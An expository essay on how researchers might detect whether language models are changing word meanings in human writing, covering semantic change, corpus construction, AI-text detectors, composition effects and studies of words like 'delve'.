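# Detecting whether language models are changing what words mean in human writing

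## What would count as a change of meaning

Words change meaning over time, a process linguists call semantic change. English *nice* once meant "foolish", and *silly* once described someone helpless who deserved sympathy. Linguists have catalogued such changes since the nineteenth century, mostly by close reading. More recently, computational linguists have built programs that search for them in a diachronic corpus, a collection of dated texts divided into periods for comparison.

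A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on such models, in November 2022. Models use some words, such as *delve*, *intricate* and *underscore*, much more often than people do in comparable text, and since late 2022 these marker words have become far more common in scientific papers, news and web pages. It is less clear whether the meanings of words are changing too, and whether the change extends to what people write without a model.

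Models now write or edit enough text to make both possible. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 showed signs of writing or editing by a large language model (LLM). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages in August 2026 had text that a model had written or edited. That share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year from January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

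### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of how language models affect language often conflate three claims: that a word has become more common, that its contexts or senses in published text have changed, and that people now mean something different by it in unaided writing, which is writing that no language model drafted or edited. None of these claims implies another. For example, a word can become much more common without changing its meaning. Each claim also needs more evidence than the one before it, because a researcher has more rival explanations to rule out.

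Showing that a word's frequency has changed requires dated texts, a count, and an estimate of how common the word would have been if earlier trends had continued. Holzwarth and colleagues found the word *these* in 50% of biomedical abstracts from December 2025, compared with the 33% projected from the 2018–2022 trend. That gap is good evidence that the way abstracts are written has changed, but it doesn't suggest that *these* has acquired a new meaning.

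Showing that a word's contexts or senses have changed requires sorting its occurrences by use and finding that the proportions differ between periods by more than chance or a change of topic would produce. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, did this for natural language processing papers, comparing about 20,000 from 2020–2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The verbs *ensure* and *utilize* both became more frequent, but their contexts moved in opposite directions. *Ensure* narrowed toward "guarantee", usually with the quality of some scientific product as its object, while *utilize* loosened from "use to the fullest potential" toward plain "make use of". Frequency counts could not have predicted either shift. The shifts are modest. In the group of examples representing the older, fuller sense of *utilize*, 60% came from the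 earlier period, and in the group for the looser sense, 56% came from the later one, so both uses were current in both periods.

Even a well-established shift in how published text uses a word doesn't show that people have changed how they use it, because a document can include words that ChatGPT prefers and the writer hasn't adopted. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and examines unscripted speech for that reason. To show that models have changed what people mean by a word, researchers need language from people who had no model at hand, a comparison with what similar people meant by the word before, and some reason to think that exposure to models caused the difference.

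Historians of ideas who use computational methods face the same problem. Zichert and Simons (2026) observe in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* that frequency curves and measured shifts in a word's contexts are rarely historical claims on their own. A historian still has to decide what a pattern can be evidence for and which other explanations to check first.

### Senses and the ways they change

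A sense is one of the distinct meanings a word can have. Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt (2018), in *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, doubt that any language has one canonical set of senses. Some dictionary makers group uses that others separate, and how finely to divide them depends on the purpose. The survey's example is *telephone*, once a device for conveying speech over a distance and now also a personal device for photography, scheduling and texting. This could be a new sense, or the old sense applied to a machine that does more, and Tahmasebi and colleagues concede that the line between a change of meaning and a change of usage is blurry.

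The same problem arises with *utilize*. Researchers who treat "use to the fullest potential" and "make use of" as two senses will report semantic change, while those who treat them as one will see the same sense used in new contexts. Researchers who define a word's senses only after looking at the results can therefore reach whichever conclusion they prefer.

Once the inventory of senses is fixed, semantic change is a change over time in a word's senses or in how its uses divide among them. The division matters because a word seldom loses an old sense as soon as it gains a new one. According to Tahmasebi and colleagues, *gay* first gained the sense "homosexual" and only later more or less lost the sense "cheerful". For a long time in between, only the proportion of uses in each sense changed. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*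 (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) repeats a restriction from historical linguistics that the innovation must change a form's meaning but not its grammatical function. A noun that people start to use as a verb therefore falls outside the definition.

The linguist Leonard Bloomfield listed nine kinds of semantic change in 1933, including metaphor and other transfers of a name from one thing to another. Four kinds matter most for marker words, and the historical examples come from Baes and colleagues:

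- Generalization: a word comes to cover more. Middle English *dogge* named a dog of a specific breed, and *dog* now names them all.
- Specialization: a word comes to cover less. Old English *mete* was food of any kind, and *meat* is edible flesh.
- Loss of force: a strong word weakens through overstatement. *Astonish* goes back to a verb meaning "to strike with thunder".
- Change of connotation: the attitude or judgment that a word conveys becomes better or worse. Old English *cnafa* and *cniht* both meant a boy servant; one sank to *knave* and the other rose to *knight*.

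Baes and colleagues leave frequency, which they call salience, off this list. They treat it as a companion measure that may contribute to a change of meaning or result from one.

It is natural to suspect that marker words are losing force, since so many of them praise or stress. Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025), in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, tested whether words that spike in frequency replace their synonyms, so that *crucial* would take the place of *essential* and *key*. In biomedical abstracts, most groups of synonyms rose together between 2020 and 2024, although the plainer adjective *important* declined. Galpin and colleagues conclude that writers mostly add *crucial* as an extra qualification. If abstracts now call more things crucial than they did in 2020, each use may well be weaker, much as *awesome* weakened from "inspiring awe"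 to general approval. That remains a conjecture, because counting uses of *crucial* cannot show what readers take the word to assert. Galpin and colleagues acknowledge that even the link between the spikes and language models, though plausible, is an assumption.

### Meaning from the surrounding words

Programs that look for semantic change rely not on definitions but on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The British linguist J. R. Firth popularized this idea in the 1950s by describing a word as characterized by the company it keeps. If a word starts to appear in different contexts, its meaning may have changed.

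*Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (Dukić, Barić and colleagues, 2025) divided about 9.5 million news articles into five-year periods and, for each period, found the nouns used in contexts most like those of a given word. Up to 2019, the closest nouns to *varijanta* ("variant") included "option", "solution" and "version". For 2020–2024, they were "delta", "strains", "mutation", "subtype" and "virus", though the program had no information about the pandemic beyond the articles themselves.

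Events in the world can flip a word's dominant use within a single five-year period, as happened with "variant", so the fact that a change came after 2022 is little evidence that language models caused it. Dukić and colleagues describe a change in the noun's dominant meaning, but a strain of a virus is arguably still a variant in the old sense. Someone who defines senses broadly could reply that newspapers had merely started to write about a different sort of variant.

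Irony is also hard to detect from surrounding words. In the data behind *Interpreting Verbal Irony* (2019), people rewrote ironic tweets to state what the writer had meant, and "a nice fella" became "a mean fella". The ironic *nice* appears among the same words as a sincere one would. If a community began using a word mostly in mockery, its meaning could reverse while the words around it hardly changed. Connotation is a milder version of the problem, because context reveals the attitude a word conveys only when there is praise or blame nearby.

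Words with several senses cause a different problem. *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance* (2012) gives the example of *bank*, which appears with *interest*, *money* and *accounts* in one sense and with *river*, *erosion* and *silt* in the other. A measure that pools every occurrence mixes the two senses, so a year of floods in the news could shift the pooled contexts of *bank* even if neither sense had changed.

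### How model output gets into a corpus

Model output can alter a corpus by three routes, and they have very different implications for human language.

The simplest way a language model can change word usage in a corpus is by generating text that someone publishes. If the corpus includes a lot of this text, its overall patterns of usage may shift toward the model's, even if everyone else writes exactly as before.

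Editing is harder to detect. Miletić and Falk note that people typically use models to improve their own text and seldom to write whole passages, and that real documents alternate between text a model has worked on and text it hasn't. The biomedical papers fit this description. Holzwarth and colleagues compared random 255-word extracts from December 2025 and estimated that a model had helped write or edit 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections.

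*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which models edited human essays from 2021. Even when the models received expert feedback and were told to make only grammar edits, they changed the meaning of the text significantly. "Meaning" here refers to the essay as a whole, which can change while every word in it keeps its ordinary sense. But editing could also produce semantic change in single words. If a model replaces every *use* with *utilize*, then *utilize* will appear in sentences whose writers meant only "use", and its meaning in the corpus will become more general. Such substitution would explain the pattern that Miletić and Falk found, even if no researcher had changed their mind about what *utilize* means.

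Adoption happens when readers and users take up a model's word choices or meanings in their own unaided writing or speech. Yakura and colleagues report evidence from podcasts and an experiment that people adopt models' word choices. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that changes in people's own vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effects of direct editing, but they did not measure this.

Generation and editing can shift the average use of a word in a corpus while no person changes at all, which is a composition effect. It is at its worst for marker words, as a little arithmetic shows. Let β be the fraction of running text that comes from a model, and suppose the model uses a word r times as often as people do. The model then supplies a share w of the word's occurrences:

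w = βr / (1 − β + βr)

In an invented but unremarkable case, a model writes a quarter of the text and uses the word ten times as often as people do. Then w is about 0.77, so the model supplies more than three quarters of the examples. If people use the word in its looser sense 40% of the time and the model does so 80% of the time, the corpus figure rises from 40% to about 71%. A mixed corpus therefore gives the least information about people for the words that attract the most attention.

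### The case of *delve*

*Delve*, the best-known marker word, shows that a word's frequency can change greatly while its meaning stays the same. The verb comes from Old English *delfan*, "to dig", and Merriam-Webster's entry for *delve* gives both digging with a spade and searching carefully for information. Models use the second, figurative sense, which is much older than chatbots.

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, found a sudden excess of style words such as *delves* in biomedical abstracts. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, associate such a word with ChatGPT only if its frequency rose sharply between 2020 and 2024, the rise had no obvious explanation, and ChatGPT used the word significantly more than people did when writing abstracts. The last condition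 excludes words like *mash*, which became ten times as frequent in the same abstracts but which ChatGPT is not known to overuse.

All three conditions concern how often a word occurs, so *delve* can meet them without changing its meaning. Printed examples suggest that this is what happened. In October 2023 a student newspaper promised a course in which students would delve into linguistics, and in July 2025 *Glamour* addressed people delving into tattoos and body art. Both use the word in its old figurative sense of searching. This evidence is weak because dictionary editors choose examples that fit the senses they already list. A proper test would randomly sample occurrences from before and after 2022.

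If the meaning of *delve* has changed, the change is most likely in its connotation. Its use in unscripted podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, in several categories to below the level that Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT. They note that the decline coincided with growing public awareness of the word as a sign of machine writing. A word that makes its user sound like a chatbot has acquired a connotation, even if its definition is the same. But the decline also coincided with the free release of a newer model, GPT-4o, so the timing alone cannot show whether stigma caused it. Word counts and lists of neighboring words are also poorly suited to detecting such a stigma.

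Most research on AI-associated shifts in vocabulary has measured only how often words are used. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, a study of word frequencies in news writing, Juzek (2026) remarks in passing that existing analyses of these shifts "concern prevalence rather than meaning". Miletić and Falk (2026) also describe word choice as underexplored beyond frequency. Their own comparison of *ensure* and *utilize* does go further, but it covers only published text.

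## Building a corpus that separates human text from model text

A corpus for this question needs comparable text from before and after ChatGPT's release, because otherwise a difference between the two periods may only reflect what the researchers collected. Historical linguists have long experience with this problem. Researchers must also separate human text from model text well enough to distinguish a change in people's usage from an influx of machine text. This requirement is new, and no available method fully meets it.

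### Periods and dates

The boundary between periods should follow the date when authors finished writing, which can be months before publication. Miletić and Falk accounted for this delay in their corpus of natural language processing papers. Their earlier period runs to December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, but the last major conference in it required final manuscripts in October. Their later period opens with a conference whose authors submitted final versions in May 2023, six months after the release. They left out the papers published in between.

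Without a gap between the periods before and after a model's release, text that people wrote before the release but published after it falls into the later period. This dilutes any change and makes it seem to start later and build more slowly. A longer gap avoids this but gives the subject matter more time to drift. Even with a short gap, Miletić and Falk found that *embedding* had become rarer and *prompt* more common, because the field had moved on to newer methods. When technical terms like these make up much of the list of changed words, the periods differ in topic as well as style.

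Writers in the earlier period also had machine help from Grammarly, a writing assistant. Miletić and Falk expect its influence to be smaller, though, because it mostly corrects grammar and suggests minor style changes.

Web pages are harder to date than conference papers, which have known deadlines. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the study, only 10–15% of pages in a snapshot had a publication date in their code, and those pages were not a random subset. The snapshot's own date is a poor substitute because every snapshot mixes new pages with old ones. This is partly why the study found signs of AI authorship in 10% of all pages in the July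 2026 snapshot but in 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release.

Another option is to use the date an archive first captured a page. The text must have existed by then, but the page may be much older. Holzwarth and colleagues discarded undated biomedical papers and used the first day of the month or season when a journal gave nothing more precise. Using the first day hardly affects yearly figures, but it can create false spikes in a monthly series.

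Authors may also revise a text after its official date. Geng and Trotta (*Human-LLM Coevolution*, 2025) suggest that many researchers noticed the best-known marker words in March and April 2024 and quickly changed their abstracts on arXiv, a server for research papers. A corpus that pairs the original submission date with the current abstract would miss the words those researchers removed.

Searching for anachronisms catches some dating errors. If a page dated 2021 mentions ChatGPT, either the date is wrong or someone has updated the text. Old text with a recent date usually contains no such clue, and it makes any change after 2022 look smaller than it was.

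### Matched sources, duplicates and earlier periods

Model text is much more common in some sources than in others, so a change in the mix of sources can look like a change in language. In samples from 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on roughly 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Venues within one academic field also differ. In *How do we know if writing is AI?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) ran economics papers through Pangram, a commercial detector. Almost half of those on arXiv had at least one 300-word passage that the detector classified as AI, compared with about a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Among papers from 2022, it flagged almost none from either source. A corpus that drew its early papers from the Bureau and its later ones from arXiv would exaggerate the effect of models on economists'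 writing.

The mix of writers also affects how often marker words appear in a corpus. Holzwarth and colleagues counted the papers that used at least one of 251 marker words. In 2022, 93% of papers from the United States and 75% of papers from China did. So before ChatGPT, marker words would have become less common in a corpus with a growing proportion of Chinese papers, even if no writer had changed how they wrote. By 2025, the figure was 97% for both countries.

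The usual remedy is to keep the sources the same across periods. Miletić and Falk kept only papers from events that took place in both periods. In a study of model use in scientific papers, Liang et al. (2025) sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each main field on arXiv and based their main analysis on introductions, the section most consistently present across fields. Matching reduces coverage. Holzwarth and colleagues required English text, a date and four standard sections of a minimum length, which cut their collection from 7.1 million papers to 1.6 million. Their results therefore describe conventional research papers, and reviews or case reports may differ.

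A simple check is to repeat the comparison within each venue. If a shift appears in the pooled corpus but in no single venue, the changing mix of venues produced it.

Duplicates also distort the comparison by making the periods on either side of the gap look more alike than they are. PubMed Central, the archive used in the biomedical study, keeps a preprint after the journal version arrives, so the same paper can appear twice. Preprints were only 1.8% of that study's sample, but a paper posted in October 2022 and published in a journal in August 2023 would fall in both periods.

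The problem is worse on the web, where many sites carry the same news story and a legal notice or product description can appear on thousands of pages. Miletić and Falk took at most 1,000 sentences per word and period for their closest analysis. If a sample of 1,000 included the same sentence from 100 copies of a notice, that sentence would make up a tenth of the evidence. Researchers can find exact copies by sorting the sentences alphabetically. To find near copies, they can compare the short word sequences in each pair of documents and, if most match, keep only the earliest document.

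The corpus also needs more than one period before 2022. With only one period before and one after, researchers cannot tell a sudden change from the continuation of an old trend, and Miletić and Falk acknowledge that smaller time slices would have given a clearer picture. The meaning of *utilize*, for example, may have been loosening for a decade, and a five-year baseline like that of Holzwarth and colleagues would make such a trend visible. Researchers can also compare early periods with each other, such as 2016–2018 with 2019–2021, to measure changes that language models cannot have caused. The baseline should start before 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the usage of words like *variant* independently of chatbots.

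### The composition effect

Even careful matching doesn't remove the composition effect, because models now write part of the text in the same venues. Suppose people use a word once in every 1,000 words and models use it 10 times as often. If models wrote 15% of a 100,000-word corpus, people would use the word 85 times and models would use it 150 times, so models would supply about 64% of its occurrences.

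Now suppose the word has two senses, A and B. People use sense B 20% of the time and models use it 60% of the time. The corpus then contains 17 human and 90 machine examples of sense B, about 46% of all occurrences, up from 20% before models arrived. A researcher would see the word become more than twice as common and its use shift toward sense B, even though no person had changed how they use it.

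In principle, a researcher could subtract the models' uses of the word. That requires knowing how much of the text models wrote, how often they use the word and how often they use it in each sense. Small errors in these estimates matter a lot. If the researcher believed that models wrote 12% of this corpus when they really wrote 15%, they would subtract 120 machine occurrences instead of 150 and estimate people's use of sense B at about 30%. The error would produce the entire ten-point rise, which would look like people adopting sense B.

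Current estimates aren't nearly that precise. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, which put model use at 35% and 18%. Both studies prompted models to produce sample text and compared word frequencies, and the results depended heavily on the choice of models and prompts. Many published estimates also count the documents a model contributed to, but the subtraction requires the share of words that models chose. When 89% of papers show signs of model help, that share could be far lower.

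Finding out how models use a word is easier, because researchers can generate the text themselves. Miletić and Falk took 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022 and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 improve each one, using ten prompts that colleagues and students said they used. The original and improved versions of each passage cover the same topic. Miletić and Falk compared their word frequencies and style, but researchers could also use the pairs to study how a model shifts a word between senses. The results would apply only to that model and those prompts, and by late 2024 researchers had moved on to others.

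### The Internet Archive study

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most careful estimates of how much new text on the open web involves a model. The study sampled pages from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, for 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025. It adapted its method from *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025), which collected 27.3 million addresses from 1996 to 2021.

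Dolezal and colleagues aimed for 10,000 addresses a month and dated each page by its first capture. They took at most one page per host, so that heavily archived sites would not dominate, and left out addresses deep within a site. They extracted the main text from each page and kept the longest paragraph. They dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English. A version of the Pangram detector then classified the text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human.

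By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites fell into one of the two AI categories, up from zero before ChatGPT's release. The cap on hosts gives a small business site the same weight as a national newspaper, so the 35% is roughly a share of sites. The share of words that people publish or read could be quite different. Dating pages by their first capture probably lowers the estimate, since some pages that the archive first saved in 2025 are older than ChatGPT.

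The reliability of the estimate also depends on the detector. Dolezal and colleagues tested four and chose Pangram because it was the most consistent across languages and page formats. It made no errors on texts of more than 50 words. However, the tests used only 20 machine and 20 human texts in each length band, and a detector that misses 14% of machine text would have a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20. The machine texts were also wholly generated, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well Pangram recognizes text that a person wrote and a model edited.

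Pangram also failed to detect the two oldest OpenAI models in the tests, which continue a given text rather than follow instructions. The zero detection rate before November 2022 therefore shows that Pangram rarely flagged human pages by mistake, but pages from that period could still include text from those older models. Pangram later gave the team a research grant, which they had applied for only after choosing its detector.

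The study did not examine the meanings of individual words, but it found that pages in the AI categories had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for other pages. If 35% of a corpus came from the AI categories, its average would be about 0.47. A word that people use exactly as before would then appear in more positive contexts, and a program that infers connotation from context could score the word as more positive. Pages in the AI categories were also more similar to one another in content. Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that style had become more uniform or factual errors more common as the AI share rose.

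### Why filtering is not enough

Deleting the pages that a detector flags can leave enough model text in a corpus to distort word frequencies. Suppose 35 of every 100 pages are model text, and the detector removes 90% of them along with 1% of the human pages. About 3.5 model pages and 64.4 human pages remain, so roughly 5% of the filtered corpus is model text. If all pages are equally long and models use a word 20 times as often as people do, the word will be about twice as common in the filtered corpus as in human writing.

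The effect on meaning is just as large. Models still supply about 52% of the word's occurrences in the filtered corpus. If people use sense B 20% of the time and models use it 60% of the time, as before, sense B would appear to have risen from 20% to 41%. The detector would have to catch about 99% of model pages to keep the word's apparent rise in frequency below 10%.

The pages a detector misses are probably not typical of model text, although this calculation assumes they are. Bestvater and colleagues explain that their detector looks for words, phrases and quirks that are more common in AI text than in human writing. The pages it misses may therefore contain fewer marker words than average model text, which would make the leftover distortion smaller than calculated.

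But the same mechanism makes filters risky for studying adoption. A detector that judges by word choice is more likely to remove text by people who have taken up a model's vocabulary. Suppose 2% of people start using a word ten times as often as everyone else, which raises human use of the word by 18%. If the detector wrongly removes 1% of human pages, and all of them come from this group, the measured rise is only 9%, half the actual increase.

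Text from before ChatGPT provides a partial check on a detector, because almost everything flagged there is an error. The open-weight detector Pew Research Center used, also from Pangram, flagged about 1% of pages from that time. In early 2021 the rate was 1.1% for .com pages and 0.4% for .gov pages, so researchers should measure it separately for each genre they use. They cannot use old text to measure how often the detector removes writing by people who adopted model usage after 2022, because the text predates that change.

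Text that a person wrote and a model edited may have no correct label. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) built a set of about 15,000 texts that people had written and AI tools had polished to varying degrees, and tested twelve detectors on it. They warn that counting minimally polished text as AI-generated can lead to misleading claims about how common AI text is. In a study of word meanings, a light edit may matter a great deal if the model changed the word being studied and not at all otherwise, but a label for the whole document doesn't show whether the model changed that word.

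The cutoff is partly a matter of choice. Pew's detector gives each page a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged pages scoring 0.2 or above, a threshold they chose to bring the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both classify the great majority of pages as human. Their totals were reasonably close, which is sufficient for estimating prevalence, but filtering a corpus requires classifying each page correctly. Machine text that a second model has rewritten and an editor has published under a person's name can also corrupt the "human" examples used to build future detectors, according to a study by Fırat Mıhcı, founder of the company HumanizeMy.ai. The study gained wider attention through TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* (2026).

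Given these problems, a detector is safest to use as a sensitivity test. Researchers can run the analysis on the full corpus, then repeat it with a lenient filter and a strict one. If the size of a shift depends heavily on the filter, model text or the filter may be responsible. A shift that stays similar across all three runs is more convincing, though it could still come from edited text that the detector misses.

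### Text that people probably wrote unaided

It is better to start with text that a model is unlikely to have touched. Archives from before 2022 are the easiest to obtain and, apart from edits by tools like Grammarly and a small amount of text from early models, contain only human writing. They provide a baseline for what people used to mean by a word, but cannot show what people mean by it now.

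Old text can be unrepresentative too. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study of 27.3 million addresses in which about 65% no longer worked on the live web in 2023. Old pages collected from today's web are only those that survived, and they may come disproportionately from institutions that maintain their sites. Archived copies largely solve this problem if the archive's coverage stays stable, but it may not. Some media organizations worry that AI companies use the Wayback Machine to scrape their articles, a concern that its director, Mark Graham, calls "understandable, but unfounded." If these organizations block the archive, their articles will disappear from later periods, and the earlier and later samples will no longer be matched by venue.

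Supervised exams are among the best written sources for the period after 2022. Their dates are exact, invigilators can keep devices out of the room, and exam boards set similar tasks every year, so scripts from 2019 and 2025 are fairly comparable. Students who revised with a chatbot may have absorbed its phrasing, which is the kind of adoption researchers want to observe. Recordings of unscripted speech, which Yakura and colleagues used, offer a similar safeguard.

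Exam scripts have serious limits, however. The writers are mostly young, they write under time pressure, and a change in the question or marking scheme can change their vocabulary. Handwritten scripts need transcription, and privacy rules may prevent researchers from using them at all. Exams that students sit at home on their own computers lose the main advantage of exam scripts, which is that students can't use a language model while writing.

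The corpus also needs to be large. Miletić and Falk had about 100 million words per period, so a word used once in 100,000 words would occur about 1,000 times. Getting as many examples from 500-word exam essays would take 200,000 essays per period. Exams are therefore best suited to testing a few fairly common words already identified in a larger, less clean corpus.

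## Measuring changes in how often words are used

Researchers can use word counts to choose which words to test for changes of meaning, including in small, clean sources such as exam scripts. To interpret a count, they also need the word's expected frequency and evidence that models favor it.

### Projecting an expected frequency

The counterfactual frequency of a word is how often writers would have used it if earlier trends had continued. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues estimated it for words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. They took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

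For each word and year, they calculated p, the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They projected the expected frequency for 2024, q, from 2021 and 2022 alone, because models could already have affected abstracts in 2023:

q = p(2022) + 2 × max{p(2022) − p(2021), 0}

The formula extends any rise between 2021 and 2022 for two more years. If the word became rarer between those years, q stays at the 2022 level. This is cautious, since a higher q makes the excess smaller.

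The excess can be expressed as a gap or a ratio. The gap, p − q, is the share of abstracts containing the word beyond the expected share. The ratio, p/q, is how many times as common the word is as expected. Suppose a word appeared in 20% of abstracts in 2021 and 21% in 2022. Then q for 2024 is 21 + 2 × 1 = 23%. If 28.2% of abstracts contained the word in 2024, the gap is 5.2 percentage points and the ratio is about 1.23. These percentages are invented, but Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 5.2 points for *potential*.

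The gap is better for finding common words and the ratio for finding rare ones. *Delves* had a ratio of 28.0 in 2024 because the word had been so rare that a small absolute rise multiplied its frequency. A high ratio is not unusual in itself. *Zika* reached 40.4 in 2017, after an epidemic.

Ratios for rare words also depend heavily on chance. If a word appeared in 30 of a million abstracts in 2021 and 40 in 2022, the formula would predict 60 for 2024. If it had appeared in 30 in both years, the formula would predict 30, so a difference of ten abstracts in 2022 would double the ratio.

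Two baseline years are not many, especially when both fall in a pandemic, so Kobak and colleagues repeated the calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023. Between 2013 and 2019, no word had a gap of more than one percentage point. In 2024, *potential*, *findings* and *crucial* each had a gap of more than three and a half points. Ordinary drift in biomedical vocabulary is evidently much smaller than the change after ChatGPT's release.

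The kind of word that became more common also changed. Kobak and colleagues took 900 excess words, meaning words that had appeared much more often than expected, and sorted them into content words, such as *convolutional*, and style words, such as *intricate*, without looking at the year each had stood out. In 2021 there were 190 excess words, nearly all of them content words such as *respiratory* and *remdesivir*. In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were style words, and two thirds of those style words were verbs. A new disease explains why authors write *remdesivir* more often, but it is much harder to think of a discovery that would make authors in every specialty write *underscores*.

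### From excess words to a share of abstracts

The gap also gives a lower bound on how many abstracts a model helped to write. Let a be the share of abstracts that went through a model, and m the share of those that contain the word. If all other abstracts contain it at the expected rate q, then:

p = (1 − a)q + am

p − q = a(m − q)

Since m − q is at most 1, the gap is at most a. The gap for *potential* therefore implies that at least 5.2% of abstracts in 2024 went through a model.

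For a single word this bound is low, because many abstracts that a model has edited won't contain that word. Kobak and colleagues raised the bound by counting abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words had a gap of 13.6 points, and a group of ten common ones, including *across*, *crucial* and *insights*, had a gap of 13.4. They averaged the two for their estimate of at least 13.5%, or more than 200,000 papers a year. By comparison, a group of four Covid words had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

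The two groups share no words, so their close agreement is reassuring. But Kobak and colleagues chose both groups to make the gap as large as possible, so they could have included a few words that were becoming more common for other reasons.

A more important assumption is that people writing without a model still use the words at rate q. If they have picked up *crucial* from reading model text, the gap grows even if no more abstracts go through a model. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this borrowing from model use. Like Holzwarth and colleagues, they expect borrowing to be the smaller effect, but the 13.5% figure depends on that assumption, so it cannot be evidence for it.

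The bound also varies a lot between groups of authors. It was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. Authors in some countries may use models more (a higher a), or they may leave more of the words that models overuse in the text (a higher m). Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting unnatural words. They suspect that true usage everywhere is closer to the highest figures.

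### Identifying the words that models favor

An unexplained rise in a word's frequency is only circumstantial evidence that language models caused it. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward compared human-written abstracts with ones a model wrote on the same subjects.

One study began with about 7,300 words that were significantly more frequent in biomedical abstracts from 2024 than in those from 2020. It went down the list from the largest percentage increase, discarding words whose rise could be explained by scientific advances or world events, such as *omicron*, until it had 50 whose rise had no obvious cause.

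Next, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each of 10,000 abstracts from 2020 in a couple of sentences, then write an abstract of about 200 words from each summary. This imitates a researcher who pastes in notes and requests an abstract, and it prevents the model from copying the original. Because the human and machine abstracts covered the same studies, a difference in subject matter could not explain a difference in vocabulary.

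All 50 words had spiked in use for no obvious reason, but ChatGPT significantly overused only 21 of them with this prompt. Other models or prompts might explain some of the remaining 29 spikes, and ordinary changes in fashion might explain others.

### Why models overuse these words

The 21 words were far rarer in the collections that Juzek and Ward checked, which included arXiv abstracts, news text and Wikipedia, than in ChatGPT's abstracts. This suggests that ChatGPT does not overuse the words simply because they are common in its training data, though OpenAI does not publish that data. Juzek and Ward also looked for a variety of English in which the words are especially common, since some commentators had suggested that *delve* came from Nigerian English. They found none, but their samples contained only about a million words for most varieties, too few to measure the frequency of rare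 words reliably.

The remaining possible cause is training on human preferences. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If raters slightly favor answers with certain words, the model may learn to use those words much more.

Meta's Llama models can be used to test this because Meta releases versions from before and after this stage of training. In their first study, Juzek and Ward measured how uncertain each version of Llama 2 was about the next word in abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. The base version's uncertainty was about the same for both, at 1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. The chat version's uncertainty was 1.05 for human abstracts and 0.89 for ChatGPT's. The later training had thus made Llama's predictions more like ChatGPT's writing. However,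 that could be due to any feature of ChatGPT's style, and an accompanying experiment with human raters was inconclusive.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct, which had further training, continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. *Underscore* occurred 4 times per million words in the Base continuations and 125 times in the Instruct ones. For *nuanced*, the rates were 0.6 and 51. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

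This is strong evidence that the overuse arises after the initial training. It does not isolate the effect of human preferences, because Instruct was also trained in instruction following and safety. Juzek and Ward consider those other kinds of training unlikely causes.

They then tested whether people prefer text with the words that Instruct favors. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for topic and length, in which one version had many more of these words. They left out the most notorious ones, such as *delve*. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. After they excluded careless responses, 4,039 ratings remained, of which 52.4% favored the version with more of the words.

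The difference is statistically significant if all the ratings are independent, but they may not be, because each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for this, but the significance test they report compares the preference with zero, not with the relevant value of 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50% and could easily be due to chance.

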